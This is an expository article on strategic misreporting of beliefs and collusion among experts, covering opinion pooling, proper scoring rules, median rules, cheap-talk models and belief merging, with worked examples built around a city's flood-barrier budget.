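# Strategic misreporting of beliefs and collusion among agents: incentives, mechanisms and detection

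## How reported beliefs become a group decision

Groups often have to act on events that nobody can observe yet, such as a flood, a loan default or the failure of a new drug. A common method is to ask several people or computer models how probable the event is and combine their answers into one figure. An agent is any member of the group that holds a belief and gives an answer, whether a person, a firm or an AI system. An agent misreports strategically when it gives an answer it does not believe because it expects to gain by doing so. Most of the theory comes from economics, statistics and computer science and concerns human experts. Studies of language models in this role are much newer.

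Suppose a city must decide how much to spend on flood barriers, an example that Wüthrich, York and Parkes also use in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*. The city asks a hydrologist, a meteorologist and an engineer how likely a severe flood is within five years. Privately, the hydrologist thinks 10%, the meteorologist 20% and the engineer 30%. If all three answer truthfully, the city averages their answers to get 20% and, at €1 million per percentage point, spends €20 million.

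The engineer's *belief* is the 30% she privately holds. Her *report* is the number she gives the city, which may differ from her belief. The *aggregation rule*, here averaging, turns several reports into one group estimate. The city then multiplies the estimate to reach its *decision*, the €20 million, and this multiplication is its decision rule. The city sees only the reports. It cannot check the beliefs even afterwards, because a flood in year three is compatible with the engineer having believed 30%, 60% or 5%. The *mechanism* consists of the decision rule and the payments or weights that follow from the reports.

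Averaging is the simplest case of the *linear opinion pool*, which multiplies each reported probability by a fixed weight and adds the results, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Stone (1961), in *The Opinion Pool*, asked when a decision based on such a pool is at least as good as the worst decision based on a single opinion. An agent's weight measures its *influence*, or how far its report can move the estimate. If the weight is one third, raising the report by 30 percentage points raises the estimate by 10. Other rules include geometric averages and products of probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that linear pooling makes sense as a fair procedure but is hard to defend as a way to make the best use of the evidence. Much of the work on misreporting still starts from linear pooling, partly because it is easy to see how an agent could manipulate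 it.

### Three motives for a misreport

The engineer thinks that the city ought to spend €30 million. If she expects her colleagues to be honest, she can report 60%, which brings the average of 10, 20 and 60 to 30. She wants to move this decision, and she exploits the aggregation rule to do it. Her report enters the estimate with a known weight, so she can work backwards from the estimate she wants. She doesn't need a private interest in barriers to do this. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) models a group whose members all want more collective wealth and have the same attitude to risk. They disagree only about the probabilities, and that is enough to make them exaggerate. A private stake, such as a share in a construction company, gives an expert a further reason to misreport.

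Another motive is to gain weight in later decisions. Many groups give more weight to forecasters with a good record instead of keeping the weights at one third each. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of the polling site FiveThirtyEight, which weighted pollsters partly by past performance. The engineer's report then counts both as a current forecast and as part of her record, and she exploits the rule that updates the weights. Reputation can have the same effect without any formula. The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which an expert cares about what the listener will think of her. In equilibrium, each message covers a range of possible observations, so the listener learns only roughly what the expert saw.

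Finally, an expert may misreport to collect a larger payment if the payment rule rewards it. Suppose the city pays each expert €1,000 minus €10 for every percentage point between the report and the outcome, where a flood counts as 100 and no flood as 0. A meteorologist who believes 20% expects €680 if she reports 20%, because she gets €200 with probability 0.2 and €800 with probability 0.8. If she reports zero, she gets nothing with probability 0.2 and €1,000 with probability 0.8, an expected €800. She may therefore tell the city that there will be no flood even if she has no opinion about barriers. Roughgarden and Schrijvers find the same incentive when experts are weighted by accuracy. If an expert's weight falls in proportion to the size of the error, an expert who believes 49% does best to report 0.

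These motives can conflict. The engineer's report of 60% helps her today but may damage her record later. Addressing one motive may also leave the others in place. For example, a better payment rule won't deter an expert from misreporting if her stake in the barriers is larger than her fee.

### What counts as a misreport, and what counts as collusion

A *misreport* is a report that the agent knows differs from its belief, whatever the outcome turns out to be. If the meteorologist says 20% and believes it, but better data would have given 5%, she has made an honest error. If she regularly makes such errors, she is poorly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated when events she gives a 20% chance happen about one time in five.

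A record of forecasts alone often cannot show whether a forecaster misreported her beliefs or was honestly mistaken. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention the "wet bias" of weather forecasters who serve the public and may deliberately report a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because people dislike being surprised by rain. A forecaster with a faulty model could produce the same record in good faith. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) offers one way to tell the two apart. The agent makes a scored report and also chooses between two lotteries, designed so that she prefers one exactly when her report is above her belief and the other exactly when it is below. An honest forecaster with a faulty model has no reason to prefer either, because her report matches her belief.

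Selective silence differs from misreporting in that the expert says nothing false. If the hydrologist declines to answer, the city averages 20% and 30% and spends €25 million instead of €20 million. She could also report her honest 10% but withhold river-gauge readings that would have changed the engineer's mind. Silence can serve the same motives as a misreport, but a payment that makes honest answers attractive does not by itself make anyone answer or hand over data.

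*Collusion* is coordination by some agents that benefits them jointly but harms the decision or whoever relies on it. The agents who collude form a *coalition*. Coordination itself is harmless and often useful. If the three experts meet, look at the gauge readings together and all come to believe 15%, their identical reports are honest and the city is better off. Dietrich and List note that such deliberation can spread information that only some members had. Experts may also agree without any contact because they have read the same published survey.

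Suppose a city takes an equally weighted average of three forecasts of the probability of a severe flood. Two come from programs that learned from the same river record, which happens to omit the worst flood of the last century. Both programs assign 5% to a severe flood and report 5%. The third forecaster, who has a longer record, reports 20%. The programs have neither misreported nor colluded, since each reports the probability it holds and takes no account of the other. But equal weights count their shared mistake twice, so the average is 10%, when it would be 12.5% if the city treated the two programs as a single source. Paying for honesty would change nothing, because the reports are already honest. The city needs different weights or different data. Matching wrong answers are therefore poor evidence of collusion on their own.

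In the other, harder case, the meteorologist and the engineer talk on the telephone the night before and both report 25%. If the call changed their beliefs to 25%, both reports are honest. If each still holds her old belief, 20% for one and 30% for the other, both have misreported by agreement. The hydrologist reports 10%, so the average is 20% either way and the city makes the same spending decision. The agreement is still collusion if they made it for gain, because it harms the city in other ways. The city no longer knows that the two experts disagree, and it may also pay them more. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) explains that forecasters whose fee depends on their score can raise their joint earnings by submitting a common figure. The city cannot tell from the reports alone whether the two experts changed their minds or agreed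 to misreport.

### Equilibrium, strategyproofness and incentive compatibility

The engineer's 60% was her best report if the others stayed honest, but they may not. Suppose each expert wants spending to be as close as possible to what her own belief calls for. The hydrologist and the meteorologist both find an average of 30% too high, so they lower their reports to 0. The engineer then has to report 90% to bring the average back to the 30% she wants. After that, no one changes her report, because the engineer is satisfied and the other two, who would like a lower average, cannot report less than 0.

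The reports 0, 0 and 90 form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. The city spends €30 million, whereas honest reports would have led it to spend €20 million. The reports also make one expert look nearly certain of a flood and the other two certain that there won't be one, although their beliefs are only 20 points apart. When agents do not know each other's beliefs, theorists use the *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*. Each agent then has a plan that sets a report for every belief it might hold, and no other plan would do better on average across the others' possible beliefs, given the plans they follow.

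A rule is *strategyproof* if no single agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The average is not strategyproof, as the engineer's example shows, but the median (the middle report) is, as long as each expert only wants the estimate to be close to her own belief. With honest reports of 10, 20 and 30, the median is 20, and it stays at 20 if the engineer reports 60 or 100 instead of 30. She could change it only by reporting less than 20, which would move it further from her belief.

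*Incentive compatibility* is a broader term than strategyproofness. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is each agent's best choice, but the term has stronger and weaker senses. In the strongest sense, which is strategyproofness, honesty is best whatever the others do. In the weaker Bayes-Nash sense, honesty is best if the others are honest too. Roughgarden and Schrijvers apply the term to rules that update weights and require that the true belief always be a best report for every expert at every step. They add that this definition does not rule out experts misreporting together. Strategyproofness does not rule it out either, because it considers only one deviating agent at a time.

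### The revelation principle and its price

According to the revelation principle, any outcome that a mechanism produces in equilibrium can also arise from a direct mechanism, in which agents report their private information, in an equilibrium where they all report honestly. In the proof, the direct mechanism uses each agent's honest report to work out what that agent would have done in the original mechanism, then does it on the agent's behalf.

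The revelation principle turns a game with misreports into one in which people report honestly, but the result is the same, including any distortion. Suppose the city asks for beliefs and promises to do the exaggerating itself. It hears 10, 20 and 30, converts them to 0, 0 and 90, takes the average and spends €30 million. Nobody has any reason to lie now, but the city is no nearer to the €20 million it wanted.

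Sometimes no mechanism can remove the distortion. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) illustrates this with the sale of a piano. The seller and the buyer each know only what the piano is worth to themselves. Each value is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. Both name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The seller gains by naming more than her value and the buyer by naming less, so some worthwhile sales fall through. In the best equilibrium, they trade only if the piano is worth at least 1/4 more to the buyer. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation captures every worthwhile trade in a situation like this. By the revelation principle, a mechanism that induces honest reports can do no better, so it also loses some worthwhile sales.

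The revelation principle guarantees that an honest equilibrium exists, but the same mechanism may also have worse equilibria, and agents may end up in one of those. A direct mechanism also requires agents to report all their relevant private information. Wüthrich and colleagues point out that a flood expert would have to report her data, her views about the data of others and her stake in the barriers. They consider that impractical and let their experts report a single probability, as the city does.

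### The quadratic score

The city's payment rule went wrong because it penalised errors in proportion to their size. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment based on the report and the outcome whose expected value is highest when the report equals the belief. If every other report does worse, the rule is *strictly proper*. The best-known example is the quadratic score, which goes back to Brier in 1950. For a report p it gives

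- 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event happens,
- 1 − 2p² if it does not.

Let b be the agent's belief. The score it expects from reporting p is

S(p) = b[1 − 2(1 − p)²] + (1 − b)[1 − 2p²].

Differentiating with respect to p gives

S′(p) = 4b(1 − p) − 4(1 − b)p = 4(b − p).

The derivative is positive when p is below b, zero at p = b and negative above it. The expected score therefore peaks only at the honest report, so the rule is strictly proper. The meteorologist, whose belief is 20%, expects 0.68 if she reports honestly and 0.60 if she reports zero, so she no longer has the incentive to misreport that the earlier scheme gave her. Neyman and Roughgarden note that many authors leave out the factor 2 and write 1 − (1 − p)² and 1 − p². Multiplying a score by a positive number or adding a constant does not move the peak, so the city can pay in any unit.

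The proof assumes that the agent cares only about the expected score. If the agent has other interests, the protection against misreporting depends on the expected loss in score, which is S(b) − S(p) = 2(p − b)². Because this loss grows with the square of the gap between p and b, it is tiny for small misreports. If the city pays €1,000 per point of score, an engineer who believes 30% and reports 31% loses 20 cents in expectation. If her report has a weight of one third, the same misreport moves the city's spending by about €333,000.

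## Exaggeration when reports are averaged

Experts may exaggerate simply because they disagree about the facts, even when they collect no fees and have no private stake in the barriers. Chambers and colleagues model this case.

### Two agents with one goal

Their smallest example has two agents, a and b, who jointly own one unit of wealth. The world has two possible states, such as flood and no flood. The group puts a share x of its wealth into an asset that pays only if there is a flood, and the rest into an equally priced asset that pays only if there is no flood. Both agents value group wealth z at its natural logarithm, ln z, which makes them cautious because ending up with nothing is infinitely bad. They disagree only about the probability of a flood, which a puts at p_a and b at p_b. The group averages their reported probabilities, r_a and r_b, and invests as an agent who believed that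 average would.

Agent a's expected utility is

p_a ln x + (1 − p_a) ln(1 − x).

Its derivative, p_a/x − (1 − p_a)/(1 − x), is zero when x = p_a. An investor with this utility therefore puts exactly her own probability of a flood into the flood asset. Since the group invests x = (r_a + r_b)/2, agent a gets the x she wants by reporting

r_a = 2p_a − r_b,

or the nearest limit if this falls below 0 or above 1. Agent b reasons in the same way.

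Suppose agent a believes 0.2 and agent b believes 0.4. If both are honest, the group acts on 0.3. But if b reports 0.4, a does best to report 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. Once a reports 0, b has to report 0.8 to bring the average up to 0.4. Agent a would then like to report −0.4 but can't, so the reports stay at 0 and 0.8 and the group acts on 0.4.

The group acts on agent b's belief because a reaches the limit of the scale first. With beliefs of 0.6 and 0.9, b reaches the limit first, so the reports are 0.2 and 1 and the group acts on a's belief of 0.6. With beliefs of 0.2 and 0.7, both agents reach their limits and the group acts on 0.5. In each case the estimate is the median of p_a, p_b and 1/2, so it is as close to the middle of the scale as the two beliefs allow, even though the reports are extreme.

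In the first example, a regards the move from 0.3 to 0.4 as equivalent to the group losing about 6% of its wealth, while b regards it as equivalent to the group gaining about 2%.

### Larger groups and rare events

For n agents and two states, Chambers and colleagues prove that the equilibrium estimate is the median of the n beliefs and the fixed values 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n. This is because agents whose beliefs are above the equilibrium estimate x want a higher estimate and report 1, while those whose beliefs are below x report 0. If k agents are above x and nobody is exactly at x, the average report is k/n, so x is one of the fixed values. If an agent's belief is exactly x, that agent reports whatever keeps the average at x.

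The flood panel had beliefs of 10%, 20% and 30%. With three experts, the fixed points are 33⅓% and 66⅔%. The median of these five numbers is 30%, which is the estimate the panel reached with reports of 0%, 0% and 90%.

If every belief is below 1/n, as can happen with rare events, all the fixed points lie above all the beliefs, so the median is the highest belief in the group. Suppose nine experts put the chance of a dam failure at 2% and a tenth puts it at 8%. Honest reports would average 2.6%, but the group acts on 8%. If the tenth expert instead believes 50%, she can raise the estimate only to 10%, compared with an honest average of 6.8%. Chambers and colleagues note that averaging therefore fails a condition called "no veto power", which requires that a belief shared by all agents but one prevail.

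### The link to betting odds

In parimutuel betting, which many racetracks use, all stakes go into one pool, and the people who backed the winner divide it in proportion to their stakes. The fraction of the pool staked on a horse acts as its price, and people often read it as the horse's probability of winning. Chambers and colleagues use Eisenberg and Gale's 1959 model of such a market. Each of n bettors has the same budget and maximizes expected winnings. Chambers and colleagues prove that the equilibrium reports in the averaging game match the way bettors with the same beliefs would split their budgets, and that the group's estimate equals the market odds.

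If bettor a puts the probability of a flood at 0.2 and bettor b puts it at 0.4, a stakes her whole budget on no flood and b stakes 80% of hers on flood. Since b holds half the money, 40% of the pool is on flood. At the resulting price of 0.4, b is indifferent between the two bets and a finds the flood bet overpriced.

The two problems have the same solution because the incentives in both depend on the same ratio. A bettor's expected return per euro on a state is her belief divided by the price. An agent with log utility gains from raising the estimate for a state in proportion to her belief divided by the current estimate, because the derivative of ln x is 1/x. She therefore shifts her report towards the states a bettor would bet on. With only two states, the median result holds whenever each agent prefers the estimate to be closer to her own belief, even without log utility.

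### Three states, where everyone loses

With two states, one agent's loss was at least as large as another agent's gain, but this need not be true with three. Suppose the possible outcomes are no flood, a moderate flood and a severe flood. One expert rules out a severe flood, while the other is certain there will be a flood. Chambers and colleagues use the same beliefs in their counterexample.

| | No flood | Moderate | Severe |
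|---|---|---|---|
| First expert's belief | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second expert's belief | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average of the beliefs | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| First expert's equilibrium report | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second expert's equilibrium report | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Equilibrium estimate | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each expert understates the probability of a moderate flood because the other already supports it, and shifts that probability to the outcome that the other rules out. As a result, the group underrates the one outcome that both think likely. Both experts would prefer the honest average, which by their own beliefs is worth about 6% more wealth to each of them. Neither can reach it alone, since an expert who returns to honest reporting only gives the other more influence.

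Without payments, a planner cannot design a game whose equilibrium outcome is always the average of agents' true beliefs, whatever messages she lets them send. Chambers and colleagues prove that such a game can implement an aggregation rule only if the rule's estimate stays the same when agents' beliefs move towards it. The average does not meet this condition. With beliefs of 0.2 and 0.4 it is 0.3, but if the second belief moves to 0.3, the average drops to 0.25. The geometric median, which is the probability distribution with the smallest total distance to the agents' beliefs, meets the condition when the number of agents is odd and at least three.

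### Do the agents need to know each other's beliefs?

Chambers and colleagues make the strong assumption that the agents know one another's beliefs and only the planner does not. This is plausible for a small panel whose members have argued for years, but much less so for a hundred forecasters who have never met. It also makes it harder to explain why the agents still disagree. If their differences came from private information, they would learn from each other's beliefs and move closer together. Chambers and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the disagreement as "stubborn", meaning that each agent sees no evidence in what the others think.

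The exact median formula depends on this assumption, but the incentive to exaggerate does not. An agent needs only a rough idea of the direction in which the others' reports will move the estimate. Suppose two agents each want to minimise the expected squared distance between the estimate and their own belief. Neither knows the other's belief, which each treats as an independent draw from a distribution symmetric around 50%. Each agent's best report is now twice her own belief minus the other's *expected* report, which is 50%. In the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each agent therefore doubles the distance between her belief and 50%, as far as the limits allow, so an agent who believes 60% reports 70%.

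If both believe 60%, the group acts on 70%, which is higher than either thinks right. If they had known they agreed, they would have settled on 60%. So in this example, assuming complete information makes averaging look better than it is. But an agent who expects the others' reports to average exactly what she believes has no reason to exaggerate. The objection therefore works against the precise numbers and against any claim that every averaged panel must polarise, but it is weak against the claim that averaging rewards exaggeration when agents expect to be outvoted.

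It does count heavily against the games that Chambers and colleagues construct to implement other rules. In those games, every agent reports the beliefs of the whole group, and the planner checks the reports against each other.

### Why a median removes the incentive

A planner who uses a median doesn't need the agents to know anything about each other. As the engineer's case showed, an expert can only push the median away from her own belief by misreporting. This keeps her honest only if her preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning she has one favourite estimate and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side. The investors with log utility meet this condition when there are two states.

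Moulin proved in 1980 that a rule that treats all agents alike is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences if and only if it takes the median of the n reports and n + 1 fixed points, which theorists call phantom voters. Laraki and Varloot (2021) restate this theorem in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*. If the rule must also return any probability on which all agents agree, the lowest fixed point has to be 0 and the highest 1. These two cancel out, so the planner has n − 1 points left to choose. When n is odd, setting half of these remaining points to 0 and half to 1 gives the ordinary median of the reports.

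Setting the fixed points to 1/n, ..., (n − 1)/n gives the same rule that exaggerated averaging produces. As with the revelation principle, the reports become honest but the estimate stays distorted. A city that can choose its fixed points has no reason to use these values. On the flood panel, the ordinary median gives 20% instead of 30%. In the dam example, where nine of ten experts believe 2%, it gives 2% instead of 8%.

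### Coalitions and lost accuracy

Strategyproofness only rules out gains for a single agent, but a median also resists manipulation by some coalitions. The median rises above its honest value only if someone whose belief is at or below that value reports a number above it, and this moves the estimate further from her own belief. The same argument applies in reverse to lowering the median. So a coalition whose members care only about the estimate can't move it without making at least one of them worse off.

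That proviso fails once one member can pay another. If the engineer on the flood panel pays the meteorologist to join her in reporting 60%, the median rises from 20% to 60%, whatever the hydrologist reports. Under averaging, the same two reports and an honest 10% from the hydrologist give 43⅓%, and even two reports of 100% give only 70%. With the median that has fixed points at 1/3 and 2/3, the pair can push the estimate no higher than 66⅔%. An ordinary median is therefore safer than an average against a minority but more exposed to a majority, which can set the estimate to any value.

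What a median costs in accuracy depends on how the experts would have behaved under averaging. Suppose the right probability is 20%, and each of three experts misses it by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that they do not learn from each other. The typical (root-mean-square) errors are then:

- 2.9 points for the average of honest reports,
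- 3.3 points for the median of honest reports,
- 5.6 points for the average when the experts know each other's beliefs and exaggerate, because the estimate is then nearly always the highest of the three beliefs.

A single honest expert would have a typical error of 5 points, so the exaggerating panel is less accurate than one honest member alone. Taking the median gives a typical error about half a point larger than averaging honest reports, but more than two points smaller than averaging strategic ones. In large groups with errors of this sort, a median needs about 57% more experts to match the precision of an honest average. If a few experts make very large errors, the median can be more accurate than the average even when everyone is honest.

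The median does worse, though, if the engineer has seen a crack in the dam and now believes 90%, because the panel's median is still 20%. The same feature that stops her from exaggerating also stops her well-founded warning from changing the median, unless she can persuade a colleague.

### Whole distributions instead of one probability

A city that is planning flood barriers may want to know the probability of every flood height, not just of one event. Laraki and Varloot study forecasts of this kind. They have in mind decisions where nobody can pay experts for accuracy, because the event is too far off or a mistake would be catastrophic.

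Laraki and Varloot's method works when the outcomes have a natural order, as flood heights do. For each height, it takes every expert's probability that the water will stay at or below that height and applies a median with fixed points to those probabilities. Together the medians form a new distribution. Whatever height the city later treats as critical, no expert can bring the group's probability for that height closer to her own by misreporting. Laraki and Varloot call this property level-strategyproofness and prove that every rule with the property has essentially this form, except that the fixed points may rise with the height.

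Laraki and Varloot recommend two versions. The first uses the ordinary median at each height. If two experts are certain of a moderate flood and a third is certain of a severe one, the group becomes certain of a moderate flood and the third expert's view disappears. The second uses the fixed points 1/n, ..., (n − 1)/n, and in the same example it gives the moderate flood a probability of two thirds and the severe one a third. Laraki and Varloot show that this second version is the only level-strategyproof rule that matches the plain average whenever each expert is certain of some outcome.

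This second version can produce strange estimates when experts are less certain. Suppose one expert assigns probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% to no flood, a moderate flood and a severe flood, and another assigns 20%, 20% and 60%. Their probabilities of "no flood" are 60% and 20%, and the median of these two numbers and the fixed point of 50% is 50%. Their probabilities of "at most a moderate flood" are 80% and 40%, and the median with the same fixed point is again 50%. The group's probability of a moderate flood is therefore zero, although both experts gave it 20%.

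This would be ruinous for the investors with log utility, since they would hold nothing that pays in a moderate flood. The first expert could prevent it by reporting 40% for no flood instead of 60%, which leaves the moderate flood with 10%. So a level-strategyproof rule can still reward misreporting when agents judge the estimate by the decision it leads to. Laraki and Varloot's guarantee covers agents who measure closeness height by height. They also consider rules that respect certainties shared by all experts. They prove that, with four or more outcomes, the only such rule that is strategyproof both for these agents and for agents who add up the gaps outcome by outcome is a dictatorship, which always adopts one expert's report.

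Chambers and colleagues leave open whether any good strategyproof rule exists for a group with common tastes when there are three or more states. Zhou proved in 1991 that no such rule exists for a wider range of preferences, but that result doesn't settle the narrower case.

### When tastes differ as well

So far the agents have wanted the same thing. In *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, Bahel and Sprumont (2020) let them differ both in their beliefs and in how they value outcomes. The group chooses an *act*, a plan that says what happens in each state of the world. The rule must be strategyproof and unanimous, meaning that it picks an act whenever everyone likes that act best. If every act is feasible, these two requirements allow only rules whose outcome in each state is some agent's favourite.

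Under such a rule, a city might do what the engineer likes best if there is a flood and what the hydrologist likes best if there is not. It could never choose a compromise that is everyone's second choice. Economists often call this state-by-state dictatorship, which is slightly too strong, because the reported beliefs can still affect which agent decides in which state. Even so, no rule that treats all agents alike can meet both requirements.

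This is consistent with the positive result about medians. Bahel and Sprumont let the group combine any outcome in one state with any outcome in another. The investors can't do that, because each euro they set aside for a flood is unavailable if there is no flood. The investors also share the same tastes. How experts with different goals report, and what a decision-maker can still learn from them, is a separate problem.

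### Beliefs stated as logical formulas

Some agents, such as databases or planning programs, state their beliefs as logical formulas instead of probabilities. Each formula marks certain situations as possible and excludes the rest. A merging rule then selects the situations that best fit the whole group's formulas. In *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011) work out which of these rules an agent can manipulate if it knows or guesses what the others will submit.

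The paper illustrates this with three friends who have to agree on a holiday. Their preferences are goals, but the same rules apply to beliefs. Each plan answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the trip is long, whether it includes the seaside, and whether it includes the mountains. Marie accepts a short stay at home, a short trip to the mountains, or a long trip to both the seaside and the mountains. Alain accepts the short mountain trip or a long seaside trip. Pierre accepts the short stay at home or the long seaside trip. For each plan, the rule counts how many answers would have to change to match the closest plan each friend accepts, then adds up the counts. Three plans tie for the lowest total, which is 1, and one of them is the long seaside trip, which Marie doesn't want.

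The seaside trip does so well partly because it differs by only one answer from the long trip to both places, which Marie does accept. If she leaves the long trip off her list, the total for the seaside rises to 2, and the group is left with the two short plans, both of which suit her.

Marie gains by pretending to be less flexible than she is, much as the investors gain by pretending to be more certain. Everaere and colleagues prove that pretending to be more flexible never helps an agent under any rule that selects the closest situations, at least on their three main measures of an agent's satisfaction. They also find a rule under which no lie helps on those measures. It counts how many agents accept each situation and ignores near misses, much like approval voting. But Haret and Wallner (2019) find that an agent can manipulate most merging procedures, even in restricted cases.

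Under all three measures, an agent gets no satisfaction from a result that contradicts her formula, however close it comes. Everaere and colleagues also try a measure that gives partial credit for results that come close. Under that measure, even the counting rule can reward lying, with just two agents who each consider a single situation possible. For probabilities of a single event, a preference for close results made the median strategyproof. But logical situations don't lie on a line, so an agent may be "above" the result on one question and "below" it on another, and there is no single middle report for the rule to pick.

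## Communication and voting when interests differ

Using an average or a median commits the city to a formula. Often the city instead listens to an expert, decides what to believe and spends what it thinks best. The expert is neither rewarded nor penalized for what she says, and nobody can check her claims, so they matter only if they change the city's beliefs. Economists call this *cheap talk*.

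*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. Suppose only the engineer knows the probability t of a severe flood, and the city considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The city chooses its spending y, measured in units of €100 million. It wants y to equal t and loses (y − t)². The engineer has a stake in the barriers and wants y to equal t + b, where b is positive, so she loses (y − t − b)². The city knows her bias b.

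### Why the engineer cannot give a precise number

If the city believed the engineer's reports, she would report t + b and get exactly what she wants. The city would anticipate this and subtract b, so she would add 2b, and so on. The city therefore can't rely on precise reports, but it can rely on vaguer ones, as an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model shows. The engineer says only which of several ranges contains t, and the city spends the midpoint of that range.

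Call the boundaries of the N ranges t_0 = 0, t_1, ..., t_N = 1. When the truth lies exactly on an inner boundary t_j, the engineer must be indifferent between the message for the range below and the one for the range above. Otherwise she would send the wrong message for values just to one side. Because her loss is symmetric, she is indifferent when the spending she wants lies halfway between the two midpoints:

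t_j + b = ½[(t_{j−1} + t_j)/2 + (t_j + t_{j+1})/2].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b.

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length a, the lengths add up to Na + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since a has to be positive, N distinguishable messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With a bias of 1/4 or more, even two messages are too many, and the city learns nothing.

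Suppose the engineer wants €5 million more than the city, so b = 1/20. Three messages are possible, because 2 × 3 × 2/20 = 0.6 is less than 1, but four are not, because 2 × 4 × 3/20 = 1.2 is more than 1. The lowest range has length 2/15 and the other two are longer than it by 1/5 and 2/5, so the boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15.

| Flood probability | Engineer's message | City spends |
|---|---|---|
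| 0 to 13⅓% | low | €6⅔ million |
| 13⅓% to 46⅔% | medium | €30 million |
| 46⅔% to 100% | high | €73⅓ million |

The ranges widen in the direction of her bias. "Low" covers a fairly narrow range because it goes against her interest, while "high" covers everything from roughly even odds to certainty. None of the three messages is false. She could also say "80%" for the whole top range, as long as the city knows the number stands for that range.

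The city's typical (root-mean-square) error is €12.6 million, compared with €28.9 million without advice. The engineer also loses from the vagueness of her messages. Average spending is €50 million whatever she does, because a city that interprets her messages correctly does not overspend or underspend on average. Her bias therefore gains her nothing on average, while the vagueness moves spending further from what she wants in individual cases. Spending is typically €13.6 million away from her preferred amount, whereas it would always be €5 million away if she could bind herself to report t exactly. She would therefore like the city to believe her, but once it did, she would add five points to her report.

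Li and Xu, in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, study a principal who needs an agent's consent to a project and can misreport the result of her own test. Even when learning is free, she may do better with a test that doesn't fully reveal the facts, because she is then less tempted to misreport. Her best test has only two results, one that leads her to propose the project and one that leads her to drop it.

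### Checking one expert against another

Suppose the hydrologist also knows t and, like the engineer, wants to spend €5 million more than the city does. The two report at the same time, and the city believes the lower figure. If t is 20% and the hydrologist reports that, the engineer cannot raise spending by saying 25%, and she does not want to lower it. So both can report honestly, and the city learns t exactly.

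The two can defeat this check by agreeing beforehand on what to report. If both say 25%, the city spends €25 million, which is what each of them wants. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, since reporting 20% alone would only reduce spending. If the city expects this collusion, it in effect faces one sender with a bias of 1/20, and communication is again limited to three messages.

Opposite biases make the check harder to set up. Suppose the hydrologist now wants to spend €5 million less than the city does. If the engineer says 25% and the hydrologist says 20%, one of them has misreported, but the city doesn't know which. To deter both, it would have to spend at most €15 million or at least €30 million. It would then have to believe that the truth lies outside the range between the two reports, even though one expert has presumably told the truth.

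Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, argues that no fully honest equilibrium of this kind is robust when experts report on a single quantity. If each expert has a tiny chance of making an honest error, reports will sometimes differ even when nobody lies, and the sensible response is to choose something between them. But the engineer can then raise spending by exaggerating. Believing the lower report fails too, because that report may be the mistaken one. Lu (2017) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of beliefs about such errors, finding that several senders reveal only ranges, just as one sender does. Lu also finds that consulting senders with small and opposite biases is best.

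### Two issues instead of one

Suppose instead that the city has to decide how much to spend on two things, barriers and drains. The engineer wants €5 million more than the city for barriers but agrees with it about drains, while the hydrologist wants €5 million more for drains but agrees about barriers. The city can ask the engineer about drains and the hydrologist about barriers. Neither gains by misreporting, and because they report on different things, the city never has to interpret a disagreement between them.

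This also works when the biases overlap. If the engineer wants €5 million more for both and the hydrologist wants €5 million more for barriers alone, the city can take the total budget from the hydrologist and the amount for barriers from the engineer. The engineer gains nothing from changing the split, because whatever she adds to one item comes out of the other. If the hydrologist overstates the total, only drains get more money, which she doesn't want.

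Battaglini (2002) shows that when several experts report on more than one issue, full revelation is generically possible however large the conflict of interest. With two experts and quadratic losses, the result requires that the experts' biases not point in the same or exactly opposite directions, and that the facts on each issue can take any value.

The experts can still gain by trading favours. If the engineer overstates the need for drains by €2.5 million and the hydrologist does the same for barriers, spending on each rises by €2.5 million. The distance from each expert's preferred budget falls from €5 million to about €3.5 million. But talking beforehand is not enough to enforce this deal, because once the hydrologist has kept her side of it, the engineer can cut her own distance further, to €2.5 million, by reporting honestly about drains. A side payment or repeated dealings might be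 enough.

Zapechelnyuk's *Eliciting information from a committee* (2013) shows that, under fairly general conditions, a mechanism can get full disclosure from experts who coordinate what they disclose if and only if no other outcome would be better for all of them. The honest budget for barriers and drains does not meet this condition, since both experts prefer the inflated one. The single barrier budget meets it when one expert wants more than the city and the other wants less, because no change would please both.

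A third expert also helps when only one expert lies. In *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (2022), a trusted mediator collects the experts' messages. The paper notes that with more than two fully informed senders, the mediator can follow the majority, so a single liar changes nothing. Two liars out of three would form the majority, however, and the paper leaves the general case of colluding senders open.

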